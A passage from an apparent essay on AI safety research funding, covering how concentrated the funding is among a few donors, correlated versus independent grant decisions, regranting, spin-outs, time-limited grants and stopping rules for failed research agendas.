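| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion, for all catastrophic risks | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
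| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Not stated |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |

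The 2025 figures for all 13 add up to about $566 million, so Coefficient Giving provided 72 per cent. Its total includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and without that its share would be 67 per cent. Some money may also be counted twice when one funder gives to another. The estimates aren't precise enough to distinguish two-thirds from three-quarters, but either share would make Coefficient Giving's opinion very important.

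The funders also overlap more than the table shows. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funds Coefficient Giving with his wife. He also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest. Both are also backing Lightcone Commons.

Organizations with different agendas often turn to the same donors too. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving granted Redwood more than $70 million over two years, in addition to its $160 million for Resolution and $29 million for FAR.AI. Coefficient Giving therefore already funds a multi-agenda portfolio, but it can't order researchers at one of these organizations to join another. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five supporters, but one of them, the AI Safety Fund, now appears to be winding down, and Schmidt Sciences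 had no open call for AI safety proposals at the start of November 2026.

Suppose an unusual but good agenda needs only one of five donors to fund it, and each would wrongly reject it half the time. If they judge independently, all five will reject it only about 3 per cent of the time. If four of them follow the fifth, the agenda will go unfunded half the time, just as it would with one donor. Setting up more organizations wouldn't help, because they would all have to ask donors who shared the same opinion.

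Independent donors make the opposite mistake, funding bad proposals, more often. If each of the five would accept a bad proposal 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one accepts it is about 41 per cent. For most research this only wastes money, which may be worth it to avoid missing good ideas. The mistake is more serious when the work could be dangerous, because one careless donor is enough to fund it.

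Timaeus got started because several people could each decide to fund it. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* says that Timaeus's first money, about $143,000, came from four regrantors, who make grants on their own judgement with money that others have provided. Manifund calculates that their stake in Timaeus would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, by the time of the Resolution grant. That is more than Manifund's whole regranting budget up to then, which was $5.2 million. Because the calculation uses Coefficient Giving's later grant as the measure of success, it shows that the four regrantors chose a project the largest donor would later want to fund, not that singular learning theory has made AI safer. An early bet on a project that Coefficient Giving never wanted to fund would score zero, even if the bet was right.

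A donor can also get more independent judgements without needing other donors' money. About 40 people can approve quick "speculation grants" for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Lightcone Commons has lined up 15 evaluators, including Yudkowsky and Soares. Those two have closed a failing programme of their own and might recognize another. Having more evaluators helps more when they think differently from one another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also consults a panel of outside organizations on disputed grants, and FAR.AI is one of the four members it names. FAR.AI knows far more than most donors about what a project needs, but it competes with some applicants for staff and money.

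New funders could reduce dependence on Coefficient Giving, though some are more independent than others. The OpenAI Foundation may become the second-largest funder, but much of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, whose models need outside scrutiny. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and no single donor dominates it, so a dollar from Astralis would probably add more independence than a dollar from the OpenAI Foundation.

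### Spin-outs, time limits and outside specialists

Several arrangements combine a single-agenda group's focus with some of the protection of a larger organization. One is a spin-out, such as METR's separation from ARC. Each organization can then concentrate on its own work, and the new one can approach donors who aren't interested in its parent.

Companies may also separate from a division to raise money. *A Q Theory of Internal Capital Markets*, by Dai, Giroud and colleagues, shows that a firm short of cash may sell even a productive division. It also finds that diversification can lower a firm's value when cash is short, because it makes such a sale more expensive. A nonprofit that spins out a team gains focus but usually no money, and it loses a place to send its staff if its remaining agenda fails. The parent becomes less diversified, while the field as a whole stays as diversified as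 before.

The merger gave Timaeus's researchers colleagues in Resolution with other approaches, whom they could join if their own approach failed. Resolution has promised its research directors freedom, which should help it recruit people with strong ideas of their own but will make it harder for its leaders to move staff from one director to another. An organization that fully commits to its researchers' independence can't also guarantee donors that it will reallocate resources quickly.

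Donors can make it easier to move money out of a failed bet by funding it for a limited time. BlueDot Impact offers between $20,000 and $200,000 for a project's first 6 to 12 months. Coefficient Giving's call for founders of new AI safety organizations, Project Tailwind, has funding stages that run from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Each new stage gives the donor a chance to reconsider the bet. A short limit works well for an experiment that attacks a chatbot, but it would push a theorist towards problems she can finish within the year. Donors could vary the interval, with perhaps a year for experiments and three to five years for theory.

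A time limit doesn't define failure, so it works best with a stopping rule. The example of the young drug companies suggests that someone other than the managers should apply the rule, because the managers have the most reason to see promise in a weak result. A donor could do this by making part of a grant depend on a finding agreed in advance. The conditional part of Resolution's grant depends instead on hiring and computing needs. This protects Coefficient Giving from paying for staff who are never hired, but not from funding an agenda that has stopped working.

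Researchers would also accept stopping rules more readily if they had less to lose by stopping. Suppose a group has 20 researchers who each cost $200,000 a year. Continuing a failed agenda for two more years would cost $8 million. A promise to pay everyone for six months while they learned a new subject or looked for a job would cost $2 million. That would save money if it led them to stop more than six months earlier. They could also report bad news without losing their jobs the next day. None of the organizations compared here seems to have published such a promise.

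Grants to outside specialists, like those of the Alignment Project, are an inexpensive way to try an agenda that needs unusual expertise, because no staff have to be reassigned. They work less well for building on a success, because the funder will then want a full-time team, and the specialist's university may not release her to lead one.
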